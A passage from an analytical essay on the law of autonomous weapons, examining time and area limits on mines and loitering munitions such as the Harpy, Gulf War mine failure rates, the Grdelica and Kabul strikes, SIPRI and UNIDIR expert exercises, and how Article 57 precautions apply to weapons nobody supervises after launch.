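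The hour starts when control of the mine ends, so the drafters treated the time limit as a substitute for that control. The time limit also restricts the area the mine can endanger. In a current of 2 knots, a mine can drift at most 2 nautical miles in an hour, but without a limit it could still be armed when it reached a shipping lane weeks later.

If the same rule applied to a fire-and-forget Harpy, the hour would start at launch, and the weapon would have to become harmless about 40 minutes before it reached the patrol area in the example mission. The rule does not apply to aircraft, but the comparison shows that the strictness of a time limit depends on how the weapon behaves. An hour is a lenient limit for a drifting mine, but a Harpy with a long flight to its target would run out of time before it arrived.

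The convention is much looser on anchored mines. States only "undertake to do their utmost" to make them harmless "within a limited time", which the convention does not define. If states stop watching the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact*, an article on the convention's history, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. One obstacle is that it binds states only if every country in the war is a party. The article still concludes that the convention has influenced customary law on sea mines.

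The law for mines on land has actual numbers. They come from the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It distinguishes three mechanisms:

- **Self-destruction** automatically destroys the mine.
- **Self-neutralization** automatically makes the mine inoperable but leaves it in place.
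- **Self-deactivation** makes the mine inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, irreversibly runs out.

At least 90 percent of activated anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or similar means must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature as a back-up. Together, the two mechanisms must leave no more than one activated mine in 1,000 working as a mine 120 days after it was laid. If 1,000 mines only just meet both limits, 100 remain after 30 days, and the back-up has to disable 99 of them by day 120.

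The rule for other remotely delivered mines, such as anti-tank mines, is weaker. They must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rate or number of days. A short summary on the UN disarmament office's website, UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, omits the feasibility qualification, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

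Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the 30-day and 120-day standards too, unless the soldiers mark and monitor the area, keep civilians out with a fence or other means, and clear the mines before leaving. This rule may be the best legal precedent for the strong claim, because it lets an army use a time limit instead of continuing human supervision.

The time limit doesn't replace all of the protocol's other safeguards. The protocol still forbids indiscriminate use and requires all feasible precautions, as well as advance warning of remotely delivered mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. It allows mines that throw fragments in a narrow arc to be used for up to 72 hours without the full set of fences and markings, but only if they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers monitor the area to keep civilians out.

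The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves. The states that joined it decided that a timer did not sufficiently limit a weapon set off by a person's presence.

In the ageing model, a timer greatly reduces the danger from mines but still leaves a serious risk. A Harpy near the hut endangers a visitor only if someone is there when it attacks a radar, whereas a mine endangers anyone who comes while it is active, however briefly they stay. With one visit every eight days, the chance that at least one visitor comes is about 2 percent in 4 hours, 22 percent in 48 hours and 85 percent in 15 days, so choosing the 4-hour setting over the 15-day one makes civilians much safer. In 30 days, the period in the protocol's standard, the chance is almost 98 percent. The standard mainly reduces the danger left after a battle, and it does not show that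 whoever laid the mines could foresee who would walk into them.

### Mines that outlasted their timers

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study of American mines in the 1991 Gulf War, shows how far field performance can differ from a stated standard. The US armed forces reported using 117,634 mines, all self-destructing, with timers set for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon said that 99.99 percent of such mines destroy themselves as designed, so about 12 should have been left.

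After the war, Kuwait divided the battlefield into seven sectors for clearance and hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of them. CMS reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had failed to self-destruct:

| Mine | Mines the US reported using | Duds CMS reported in its sector |
|---|---|---|
| Gator, anti-tank | 89,235 | 205 |
| Gator, anti-personnel | 27,535 | 841 |
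| RAAM, anti-tank | 432 | 746 |
| ADAM, anti-personnel | 432 | 185 |
| Total | 117,634 | 1,977 |

The RAAM line cannot be right, since CMS found more duds than the US said it had fired. Either CMS misidentified some mines or American forces used more than they recorded, and GAO did not resolve the discrepancy. The Pentagon said GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies and objected in particular to its reliance on the CMS data. GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no other figures and had used the same data in its own study. The Pentagon's project manager for mines had also visited the clearance operation and thought CMS recorded its finds thoroughly and accurately.

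The main result holds even without the disputed lines. Counting only Gators, CMS found 1,046 duds in one sector, while American forces used 116,770 mines in the whole war. That is a failure rate of about 0.9 percent, or 90 times the rate the Pentagon gave. The real rate was probably higher, because the other six sectors and Iraq may have contained more duds. But it would be lower if American forces dropped far more Gators than they reported.

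The Army's own field manual already gave a higher failure rate than the Pentagon did, with 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines failing to self-destruct as intended. In one post-war test of the Volcano mine system, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, though only one was a dud that could still explode. An Army study from 2000 found that more than 7 percent of RAAM mines with short timers were duds, as were more than 10 percent of those with long timers.

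A mine that fails to self-destruct may still be unable to explode when someone steps on it, because its battery should be dead within 120 days. The Pentagon said this back-up was more than 99.999 percent reliable. But former CMS staff treated the duds as hazardous, and some told GAO that they thought they had seen Gators explode by themselves more than a year after the war, possibly because of the desert heat. The 0.9 percent is also well below the 10 percent that Amended Protocol II allows after 30 days, so the mines may have met the legal standard while falling far short of the Pentagon's claims.

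Tests at a proving ground did not predict this. The Pentagon's mine office told GAO that it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines over 14 years and that none remained live afterwards. On a battlefield, mines land on slopes, in soft sand and on concrete, where they are less reliable, according to Army manuals. Under Pentagon procedures, bomb disposal teams allow for timer errors by waiting 22 days before they deal with Gator duds, about 50% longer than the longest timer setting of 15 days.

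A weapon can also stop operating before its time limit. American scatterable mines begin to self-destruct when 80 percent of the set time has passed, so those on a 4-hour setting start after 3 hours and 12 minutes. This benefits civilians, but a commander cannot rely on the minefield to hold off an attack for the full four hours.

### When an aircraft's time runs out

A mine needs hardly any energy to remain active, whereas an aircraft burns fuel for as long as it flies. A Harpy has to come down within hours even if its timer and software both fail. Its time limit is therefore more dependable than that of a mine, which can stay active for weeks after its timer should have destroyed it.

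A time limit is a useful back-up for an area limit because it also limits how far a weapon can travel. If jamming makes a weapon's position estimate worthless, the weapon may leave its search area without warning, but its clock still works. A Harpy NG flying at 120 km/h can travel at most 40 km in 20 minutes.

Fuel sets the wrong limit. Engineers give a weapon nine hours of endurance so that it can fly far and search for a long time, which is unrelated to how long the crew's information about the ground stays accurate. A crew that wants the search to end after 20 minutes has to rely on software, as with a mine's timer. If that software fails, the weapon can keep searching until its fuel runs out. Where the design permits, loading less fuel would enforce a short limit more reliably.

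The weapon also has to go somewhere when its operating time ends. Some loitering munitions can land and be reused, but they need working navigation and a safe place to land. The fire-and-forget Harpy must have enough fuel left to reach the place its crew chose for self-destruction. If India's former chief of defence staff is right that a Harop ran low on fuel and hit the Kirana Hills, that weapon struck something nobody had chosen. One case does not show how often this happens, and he did not explain what the weapon's self-destruct mechanism did.

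If self-destruction fails, the aircraft crashes with its warhead on board. It no longer searches for radars, but it endangers whoever finds it. The Gulf War figures give reason to distrust failure rates based only on proving-ground tests. Useful tests for a loitering munition would include jamming, bad weather, low fuel and damage from enemy fire. Amended Protocol II does not require any of this for a weapon in flight, because it defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground or another surface.

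An aircraft that lands and waits is harder to classify. In Ukraine, both sides have landed small attack drones beside roads to wait for vehicles, usually with a pilot watching through the camera. A parked drone uses much less power than a flying one, so its fuel or battery no longer guarantees a short operating time. If software instead of a pilot launched the final attack whenever a vehicle came near, the weapon would behave much like an anti-tank mine. A lawyer could argue that it fits the protocol's definition of a mine, since it would be on the ground and would explode because of a vehicle's presence. If so, it would need a self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up, where feasible.

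Other people also need to know when the time limit ends. The protocol requires armies to record the self-destruction periods of remotely delivered mines. According to an Army report quoted by GAO, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions in the Gulf War without reporting or recording them, and American units later drove through minefields they had not known about. Ground troops advancing under a Harpy patrol would face a similar danger. If they captured an enemy radar that was still transmitting, they would have to switch it off at once unless they knew that the last Harpy had run out of fuel.

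## Civilians who arrive and conditions that change after launch

Events after launch can mean that a planned strike should no longer go ahead. For example, the enemy's radar may be captured while it is still transmitting, civilians may arrive, the radar may move next to a hospital, or its crew may surrender. The strong claim holds only if the limits keep the weapon away from such a target or end the attack before the change happens.

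The table shows whether each limit would prevent a Harpy strike after each kind of change.

| Change after launch | Target category | Area limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians arrive near the radar | No. The radar still matches | No. The boundary does not keep people out | Partly. Fewer changes happen in a short time |
| The radar moves beside a hospital | No. It is still an enemy radar | Yes, if the crew excluded the hospital with a wide enough margin | Partly. A short limit leaves less time for the move |
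| Friendly troops capture the radar | Not in practice. The signal is the same | Only if the crew excluded places the troops could reach | Yes, if it expires before they arrive |
| The enemy abandons the radar | Only if someone switches it off | No. The radar has not moved | Partly. A short limit leaves less time for this |
| The radar's crew surrenders | Only if they switch it off | No. They are still inside the area | Hardly. A surrender can take seconds |
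| Friendly troops advance past the radar | No. They do not affect its signal | Yes, if the area starts beyond their reach | Yes, if it expires before they arrive |
| A ceasefire begins | No. The radar still matches | No, unless the crew knew which places it would cover | Yes, if the crew knew the starting time |
| The military advantage disappears | No. The signal does not show the radar's value | No. The value can change anywhere | Only if the crew knew when the advantage would end |

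The target category prevents few of these strikes because it describes the object, while most of the changes affect the object's surroundings or the value of destroying it. Two of the rows are legally less clear. An abandoned radar may still be a lawful target if the enemy could come back for it. The law protects soldiers who surrender, but their radar can remain a military objective, so striking it is different from targeting them.

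Area and time limits work well against changes that the crew can predict. A commander usually knows roughly where friendly troops are going. Suppose they can advance at no more than 20 km/h, and the Harpys fly for 1 hour 40 minutes to their patrol area and then search for 20 minutes. The troops can cover at most 40 km before the search ends, so they are safe if the patrol area starts more than 40 km ahead of their position at launch. If the Harpys used their full nine hours, the distance would have to be more than 180 km. A ceasefire with an agreed starting time is just as easy to plan for. But if negotiators unexpectedly announce one while the weapon is in the air, the limits do not help unless the time limit happens to expire before the ceasefire starts.

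A loss of military advantage is especially hard to detect. If a radar threatens a planned air raid and the commander cancels the raid, destroying the radar achieves much less, so a strike that was proportionate with two civilians nearby may now be excessive. The weapon cannot sense this change because the radar still sends the same signal and has the same people around it.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

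Two well-documented attacks with human-controlled weapons show how late people can come into view and how little it may help to have a human watching.

On 12 April 1999, during the air campaign against Yugoslavia, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the line was part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A five-carriage passenger train was crossing the bridge, and both of the aircraft's guided bombs hit the train. At least ten people died and at least 15 were injured.

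A committee reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its report quotes General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, who said the pilot had launched the first bomb from many miles away and was guiding it on a screen about five inches wide. The pilot was staring at his aim point when the train appeared, less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb.

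Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed NATO's cockpit video, disputed this. He concluded that the crew had much longer to react than NATO said and had deliberately targeted the train. The committee thought this unlikely, because the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only after the bomb was in flight. It thought the person guiding the bomb probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react, even on Wenz's timing. A train at 60 km/h travels more than 100 metres in 7 seconds, and Wenz estimated the bridge was 50 metres long. A train can therefore reach an empty bridge during the last few seconds of a bomb's flight.

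The attack could hardly have been more limited in area or duration. The crew had chosen one aim point on one bridge, and the bomb was presumably in the air for a few minutes at most. Better information about rail traffic might have helped more than tighter limits. Amnesty International argued, in a passage that the ICRC includes in its online casebook, that NATO might have been able to wait until the train had crossed.

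The second bomb is harder to excuse, because by then the crew knew they had hit a train and had time to think about it. According to Clark, the pilot believed he still had to destroy the bridge, so he circled back and aimed at the end farther from where the train had come. Smoke and cloud hid the bridge as the bomb approached. The train had slid forward, and the bomb hit it again. Amnesty thought the second strike appeared to breach the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate.

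### The Kabul strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a car in a courtyard and killed three men and seven children. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and American forces were expecting another.

*General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), the transcript of a briefing by the general responsible for operations in Afghanistan, gives the US military's account of the day. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. At 8:52 a.m. one arrived at a compound that American forces linked to the local branch of Islamic State. They had up to six drones watching the compound and followed the car for about eight hours. At 4:51 p.m. it backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport,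 and the missile hit it at 4:53. The team chose that moment partly because they thought striking a stationary car would reduce the risk to civilians. They also set the missile to explode inside the car. They reported two adult men at the scene, one in the car and one beside it.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. The people watching him load water containers had mistaken the containers for explosives. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises an inquiry by the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, who interviewed 29 people, including 22 directly involved in the strike. He found no violation of law and blamed errors in execution, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. The full report is classified.

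According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, the inquiry found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound. Said told reporters that the drone team "100% did not pick up on the child." Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that he also thought the airport attack had put the team on high alert, which made them more likely to see a threat. One witness, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, learned only about 25 minutes after the strike that civilians had been "masked in the courtyard".

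The Kabul strike is better evidence about how people monitor a target than about changes after launch. At least one child was in view before the missile left the drone, and the car would have been the wrong target even on an empty road. In eight hours the team learned a lot about the car's movements, but the car had been in the courtyard for only two minutes. The team misread the courtyard even though their view of it was almost live.

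Both cases are good evidence against relying on supervision alone. A defender of the strong claim can also use them to argue that if operators who are watching closely can miss a child or bomb a train twice, a weapon that nobody watches may not be much worse. But the failures of supervision don't make the limits any better, and at Grdelica very tight limits had failed too. Two disasters also can't show how often supervision fails. When an operator sees a child and holds fire, there are no deaths to investigate, so the public record mostly leaves out the strikes that supervision prevented.

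### The SIPRI exercise

Experts often say that the right limits depend on the context, which makes their views hard to compare. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun 2024) describes an exercise that tried to solve this problem by asking experts to judge specific weapons and missions. SIPRI ran it in Stockholm in January 2024 with 22 experts, including military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, academics, and people from civil society and the ICRC. Most specialized in humanitarian law. The group first considered whether each weapon's design and intended use were acceptable at all, and then what restrictions a particular mission would need.

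One hypothetical weapon, the Alpha-100, is an anti-armour loitering munition. It can search 20 km² for up to two hours, using infrared cameras and laser sensors to recognise tanks and other armoured vehicles by their shape, heat and height. Its blast reaches only about 3 metres. It cannot recognise people, and its makers have not trained it to recognise civilian objects. An operator can supervise it when communication is possible, but it is meant mainly for areas without communication, where nobody can call it off.

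SIPRI then changed the weapon and its surroundings:

| Version | Targets | Recognition method | Accuracy in good conditions | Where a state would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Tanks and armoured vehicles | Fixed rules | 85% | An unpopulated combat zone |
| Alpha-500 | Tanks | Machine learning | 95% | Countryside between two villages |
| Alpha-500, extended | Also pick-up trucks with gun turrets | Machine learning, with extra criteria for the trucks | 88% | Around a highway that civilians normally use |

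Most participants tolerated using the original Alpha-100 against tanks in an area free of civilians, mainly because a tank would still be a lawful target at the end of two hours, so users could judge it further in advance. This is close to accepting the strong claim for one kind of mission. But the scenario avoids the most difficult change by stating that the zone is unpopulated and that nobody has seen civilians there since the war began. Even so, some participants would allow attacks only on large, stationary, militarily important targets. A few objected on ethical grounds to any autonomous attack on a tank with people inside.

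They disagreed more about accuracy. Many thought 85 percent was too low for any use, especially since it fell to 65 percent in cluttered surroundings. Others wanted to know how the weapon failed, and could accept a 15 percent failure rate if it simply hit the ground without causing excessive harm to protected people or objects. This is a sensible question, because a weapon that misses tanks could have the same accuracy score as one that attacks tractors.

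The group split roughly in half over machine learning, even though it raised the accuracy to 95 percent. One half thought it made the weapon too hard to understand and predict, while the other thought strict limits on area and time could make up for that. Everyone seemed to agree that a weapon must not keep learning after activation, because it could change what it attacks without its users knowing.

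All participants wanted much stricter controls for the pick-up trucks. A tank is military by nature, but a pick-up is a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, and that use can change after launch. More than half thought autonomous weapons should never attack such objects. The rest thought such attacks could be lawful in some places, depending on the military advantage and on what other weapons were available.

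The possible presence of civilians also made everyone want stronger controls, but participants disagreed about whether to rule out autonomous weapons wherever civilians might be present. Some would accept them with a smaller area and a shorter time limit, or if the target was valuable enough to justify more risk. Many said the weapon would need an operator who watched it in real time and could intervene. Participants also disagreed about weapons that nobody can call off. Many thought that control includes being able to cancel an attack until the last minute, while others thought this was desirable but not legally required.

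A second imaginary weapon, which attacks soldiers in trenches, raised the question of surrender. It can search for up to 20 minutes and is programmed not to attack people who hold their arms above their heads. The group split evenly over it. Opponents thought the risk of killing wounded or surrendering soldiers was too high, and doubted that software could recognise every sign of surrender. Supporters replied that users make this assessment when they activate the weapon, and that the law allows some delay before the strike. But even a short delay is a problem, because soldiers can surrender in seconds.

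Most participants became uncomfortable when a mission had more than one source of unpredictability, such as a target whose status could change and an area where civilians might appear. They also agreed that users need to know how civilians move in the wider area beyond the target area. Civilians who arrive after launch come from outside the target area, so the crew could not anticipate them from information about that area alone.

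The exercise is good evidence of what a small group of specialists would accept, but not of how a real weapon would perform. A group with fewer lawyers might have given more weight to ethics.

### The UNIDIR scenarios

Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), of the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, provide a much larger set of cases in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*. One volume contains 29 scenarios from a fictional war between states, with 10 on land, 11 at sea and 8 in the air. Another volume covers a war between a state and an armed group. The scenarios don't specify weapons, so that states can add their own systems and rules.

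The air scenario AIR-301 resembles a Harpy mission. A mobile air-defence system is hiding in a crowded city and threatening the attacker's aircraft. It transmits only briefly, often moves between narrow streets and imitates civilian communication signals. Commanders are considering whether to use an autonomous weapon, which could strike while the system is transmitting or moving between positions. Waiting for clearer identification might let the air-defence system move deeper into the city.

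Each scenario has conditions that users can change. In the favourable version of AIR-301, several sensors give the same location for the system to within one city block, and there are fewer civilians than usual nearby. In the adverse version, the system is among homes and shops in a busy area. In the uncertain version, the number of civilians changes unpredictably.

A crew could enter the same target category, area limit and time limit in all three versions, so the settings alone would not distinguish the launches. The judgment at launch might be sound in the favourable version and wrong in the adverse one. In the uncertain version, the crew could not know whether conditions would be favourable or adverse when the weapon arrived.

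Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask how users would take care to spare civilians if they lost contact with the weapon, whether the weapon can detect civilian movement and abort, and what would keep the proportionality assessment valid until immediately before each strike. In another scenario, AIR-303, troops gather along 30 to 40 km of border, with command posts beside civilian buildings. The user has to consider a weapon that tracks the units as they scatter and attacks when they become exposed, possibly with civilian vehicles on the same roads.

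The compendium deliberately draws no legal conclusions. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) describes it as a reference tool for governments working out their own positions. According to UNODA, UNIDIR previewed the scenarios during the UN talks in March 2026 and scheduled four workshops on them for delegates to the next session, from 31 August to 3 September.

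### Calling off a strike

An operator with a working link could in principle respond to any change in the table. For some changes, the operator does not need to see the target. Headquarters will usually know about a ceasefire, a cancelled air raid or an advance by its own troops, and could send one order to stop every weapon in the air. Because the order is short, it may get through on a link too weak to carry video. It needs protection against forgery, because an enemy who could fake it could stop every attack.

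If civilians arrive after launch, the operator needs a live view and has to notice them in time to stop or divert the attack. A Harop operator can call off a dive until a few seconds before impact. At Grdelica, according to Clark, the train came into view too late to divert the bomb. In Kabul there was time to stop the strike, but nobody noticed the child.

The link may also fail where people most need it. Bruun describes the ability to attack where communication is impossible as one of the main military advantages of autonomous weapons. A state that buys a weapon for this reason should expect to lose contact in some attacks where circumstances change.

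Designers therefore have to decide what the weapon will do if it loses its link. If it carries on by default, a lost message can lead to an unlawful strike. Aborting by default is better for civilians, because a lost message then means only that the attacker forgoes a strike and perhaps loses a weapon. But it has a serious military drawback, because the enemy can protect a radar by jamming the link.

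A compromise is a short time limit that an operator can renew. Each confirmation would let the weapon attack for another ten minutes, for example, after which it would have to stop until it received a new one. This deals well with ceasefires and cancelled raids. It helps civilians only if someone checks the site again before each renewal, and even then people can arrive between checks. At the village well in the ageing model, the chance that someone is there would rise to about 6 percent by the end of each ten-minute period.

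A weapon that detects civilian objects with its own sensors does not need a link to do so. SIPRI's Alpha-500 deactivates itself if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of a potential target. This is far more than the 3-metre reach of its blast, but a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in less than a second and a half. If the weapon could no longer turn away in the last ten seconds, it would have to look for cars within about 140 metres at that speed. The description covers objects such as buses but does not mention people on foot.

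A sensor can also miss people who are indoors or under trees, as the drone team in Kabul missed people in a courtyard. Suppose a camera detects nine out of ten people in the open, but half of the visitors to the well are inside a pump house. Without the camera, the chance of striking while someone is there is 11.7 percent after two hours. Based on its test results, the camera would cut this to about 1.2 percent, but the real figure would be about 6.4 percent.

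Many radars have a crew of soldiers close by, so a rule to abort whenever anyone is near would cancel most strikes on these radars. The weapon would have to distinguish the crew from civilians, which is much harder than detecting people. Article 36's advice to judge each attack as if the weapon could not detect civilians is therefore still sensible, even for a weapon with a good camera.

Calling off a strike can also be dangerous, because a weapon that turns away in the last few seconds of a dive may not be able to reach the place where its crew planned for it to self-destruct.

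### Whether recall is one more limit

Critics can argue that anyone who wants to be able to recall the weapon has already given up the strong claim that the crew's judgment at launch is enough. A defender can reply that recall is just one more limit, because the crew decides the conditions under which the weapon must stop, as well as what it may attack, where and for how long.

The reply works for rules that the crew or the designers fix before launch. Examples are a Harpy that breaks off its attack when a radar stops transmitting and a weapon that aborts when it loses its link. Nobody judges the individual strike in either case. The defender must admit that the original three limits were not enough, but this is a small concession if the additional rule works.

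A general order to stop is also compatible with the strong claim. When headquarters recalls every weapon because of a ceasefire, someone makes that decision after launch without having to know anything about a particular radar or the people near it.

The reply fails when an operator watches a target and decides whether the civilians there make the strike excessive. Even if the operator's veto is called a "limit", using it requires contextual judgment about an individual strike, which nobody needs to exercise according to the strong claim. Many of SIPRI's experts wanted this kind of supervision in populated areas. Bruun says it would take the weapon outside the exercise's definition of an autonomous weapon, although that definition allows for an operator who can override the weapon.

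The defender could avoid the need for a veto by adopting a stricter rule under which the weapon aborts if it detects any civilian. Then nobody has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage during the flight. This might work well for an uncrewed radar in open country. Elsewhere it depends on a detector that can find civilians and distinguish them from soldiers, and the enemy could protect a radar by placing it near civilians. The rule would also cancel some strikes that the law allows. To carry out those strikes, a commander would need someone to judge them one by one.

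## Whether judgment about context can be exercised in advance

People must judge a strike beforehand if nobody will judge it when it happens. Premise 4 is that they can do this when the limits are tight enough. Whether a judgment made hours before the strike satisfies the law depends largely on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which sets out the duty to take precautions.

### The duties in Article 57

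The article opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. More specific duties follow:

| Duty | Whom the text addresses | What a fire-and-forget Harpy crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Check the signal library and any known sites before launch |
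| Choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | The same people | Consider other weapons before launch |
| Decide against an attack if its expected civilian harm is excessive | The same people | Estimate the harm before launch |
| Cancel or suspend an attack if a serious problem becomes apparent | Nobody in particular | Nothing after launch |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | Nobody in particular | Warn a whole area, but not the site it will hit |
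| Choose the objective that endangers civilians least, if several offer a similar advantage | Nobody in particular | Exclude the dangerous sites it knows about |

People can carry out most of these duties before launch, which supports the strong claim. None of the duties refers to an operator or a radio link. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, points out that humanitarian law contains very little about how people must control weapons, so lawyers have to infer any limits on autonomy from general rules addressed to people. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can stop.

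### To whom a problem becomes apparent

An attack must stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The text does not specify to whom this must become apparent.

The rule could be read to mean that a problem becomes apparent only when the people in charge of the attack learn of it. A crew that isn't watching would then never have to cancel an attack. This reading fits the wording, but it rewards an army for not looking. If two crews attacked the same radar with similar weapons, only the crew with a camera could break the rule.

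The knowledge could also come from elsewhere in the force. Suppose a forward observer sees civilians gathering at a radar and tells headquarters, which has no way to reach the weapon. The treaty makes no exception for this case. The customary rule, as the ICRC words it, requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, and headquarters has no feasible way to do either without a link. The difference matters because only the customary rule binds Israel and India.

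The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025 and since updated, says that commanders need up-to-date information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It adds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions "on their own", because the duty to cancel continues after people have issued them. The paper thus directly rejects the strong claim. Its reading of the article is sensible, since a duty that lasts throughout the attack would achieve little if an army could avoid it by not watching. But "where feasible" still leaves room for attacks that nobody can watch.

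The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a blog post and not a formal position, holds that people may sometimes meet their duties, including the duty to cancel an attack, by relying on the weapon. A simple example is a Harpy that breaks off its dive when a radar goes silent. This works only for problems that the weapon's sensors can detect. The Harpy would not detect a family sheltering beside the radar, because they emit no radar signal. The position paper is stricter and says that such a feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions.

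### One attack or many

All these duties concern "an attack", so their effect depends on what counts as a single attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, but this definition does not settle whether one launch over a wide area is one attack or many.

The ICRC holds that a weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and strikes a specific person or object, and that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. The paper argues that humans must make the legal assessments, and no human takes part after activation. Amended Protocol II is a precedent, because several of its duties begin when soldiers lay a mine. A Harpy has one warhead, so a launch can lead to only one attack, but the crew has to assess every strike the weapon might make.

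In the earlier example of ten radar sites, a strike on the one beside the flats would kill about twenty people. A crew that may assess the launch as a whole can rely on the average of two deaths. But according to the ICRC, the crew must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, wherever in the area they happen. A crew that thinks twenty deaths excessive for one radar would then have to exclude that site or not launch.

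The same question comes up when several weapons fly together. Suppose a commander sends ten Harpys, expecting each to destroy a different radar, and one of the strikes also kills twenty civilians. If the operation counts as one attack, those deaths are weighed against the destruction of all ten radars, and the attack might be proportionate if it opens the way for a major air campaign. But nine of the strikes harm no civilians, and the other kills twenty for a single radar, so merging them makes the worst strike look better than it is.

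Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that they judge military advantage from the attack "as a whole". The ICRC partly accepts this, and gives the example of loitering weapons sent against radars during a larger attack on an enemy's air defences. The advantage of each strike can then include its contribution to the larger attack, so destroying the radar by the flats may count for more than it would alone. But the commander still has to assess the proportionality of each strike, and the larger attack must be a finite event with defined limits.

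The campaign group Article 36 (2016) argued that the law requires human judgment and control over individual attacks, and that an ever broader idea of "an attack" could dilute this judgment until it meant nothing. If a week of strikes across a province were one attack, a single approval would cover all of them. In its later paper on target profiles, Article 36 added that an attack needs boundaries in space, time and concept, and that nobody should merge distinct military objectives into one. Additional Protocol I already forbids an army to bombard a town as if the separate military objectives in it were one.

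The two organisations disagree about when people must judge a weapon that can strike several times. Article 36 wants a new legal decision before each attack. Under the ICRC's reading, a crew could judge four possible strikes before take-off if it could foresee them well enough, but it would have to allow for all "reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes" between activation and strike. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on target types, area, duration and number of strikes, and it wants to confine these weapons to places without civilians.

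The position paper also says that designers should let users monitor and deactivate a weapon. If they do not, it requires a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism with a back-up, so it apparently accepts some weapons that nobody can deactivate. This is in tension with its statement that instructions issued in advance are not enough. The ICRC may mean that an attacker must keep the ability to intervene wherever that is feasible, and must otherwise choose a setting in which hardly anything can change. Under that reading, a Harpy hunting a warship's radar far out at sea might be acceptable, but a Harpy over a town would not.

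Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that people cannot completely fulfil the duty to verify a target when they activate the weapon. The duty applies to the actual object attacked, so it continues until somebody or something has identified that object. Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and selecting the individual target. In a Harpy mission, people could do nearly all the work on the first three tasks before launch, but only the seeker selects the individual radar. If friendly troops have captured that radar, the seeker still selects the wrong object, even though people may have done their part correctly.

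### What was feasible at launch

The best-known reply is *Out of the Loop* (2013), by Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College. They stress that Article 57 requires feasible precautions, meaning those that are practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. If a surveillance drone could narrow down the enemy's position before an autonomous weapon flies in, the attacker must use it when feasible, but not when the drone would face too much danger or is needed elsewhere for a more valuable mission.

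The law also judges proportionality by what the attacker could reasonably expect, not by what happened. Schmitt and Thurnher imagine an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack is lawful if five deaths would not be excessive. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related objection that critics hold autonomous weapons to a stricter standard than the principle of distinction sets for anyone else.

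Conservative settings are meant to deal with uncertainty about context. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a person could set the maximum acceptable civilian harm for each kind of target before launch. They think accepting one civilian death to destroy an enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. If at some point a tank did not justify even one death, the commander would not use a weapon with that setting. More advanced weapons could receive a new threshold by radio during the flight, or adjust it automatically under rules that people had written.

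Under this approach, humans still make the proportionality decision by choosing where to send the weapon and how to set it. But a threshold of one civilian is useful only if the weapon can count civilians, and the Harpy's seeker cannot detect them. Its crew can be cautious only by choosing a safer area and a shorter search. Those choices may be enough over empty desert, where the threshold would hardly matter.

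Judging the crew by what they knew at launch answers the objection that they could not see the target later, but only for the duties of verification and proportionality. The duty to cancel an attack concerns what people learn after launch, so the dispute there is over the choice of weapon. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher largely agree, saying the law forbids using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or seriously endangering its operator.

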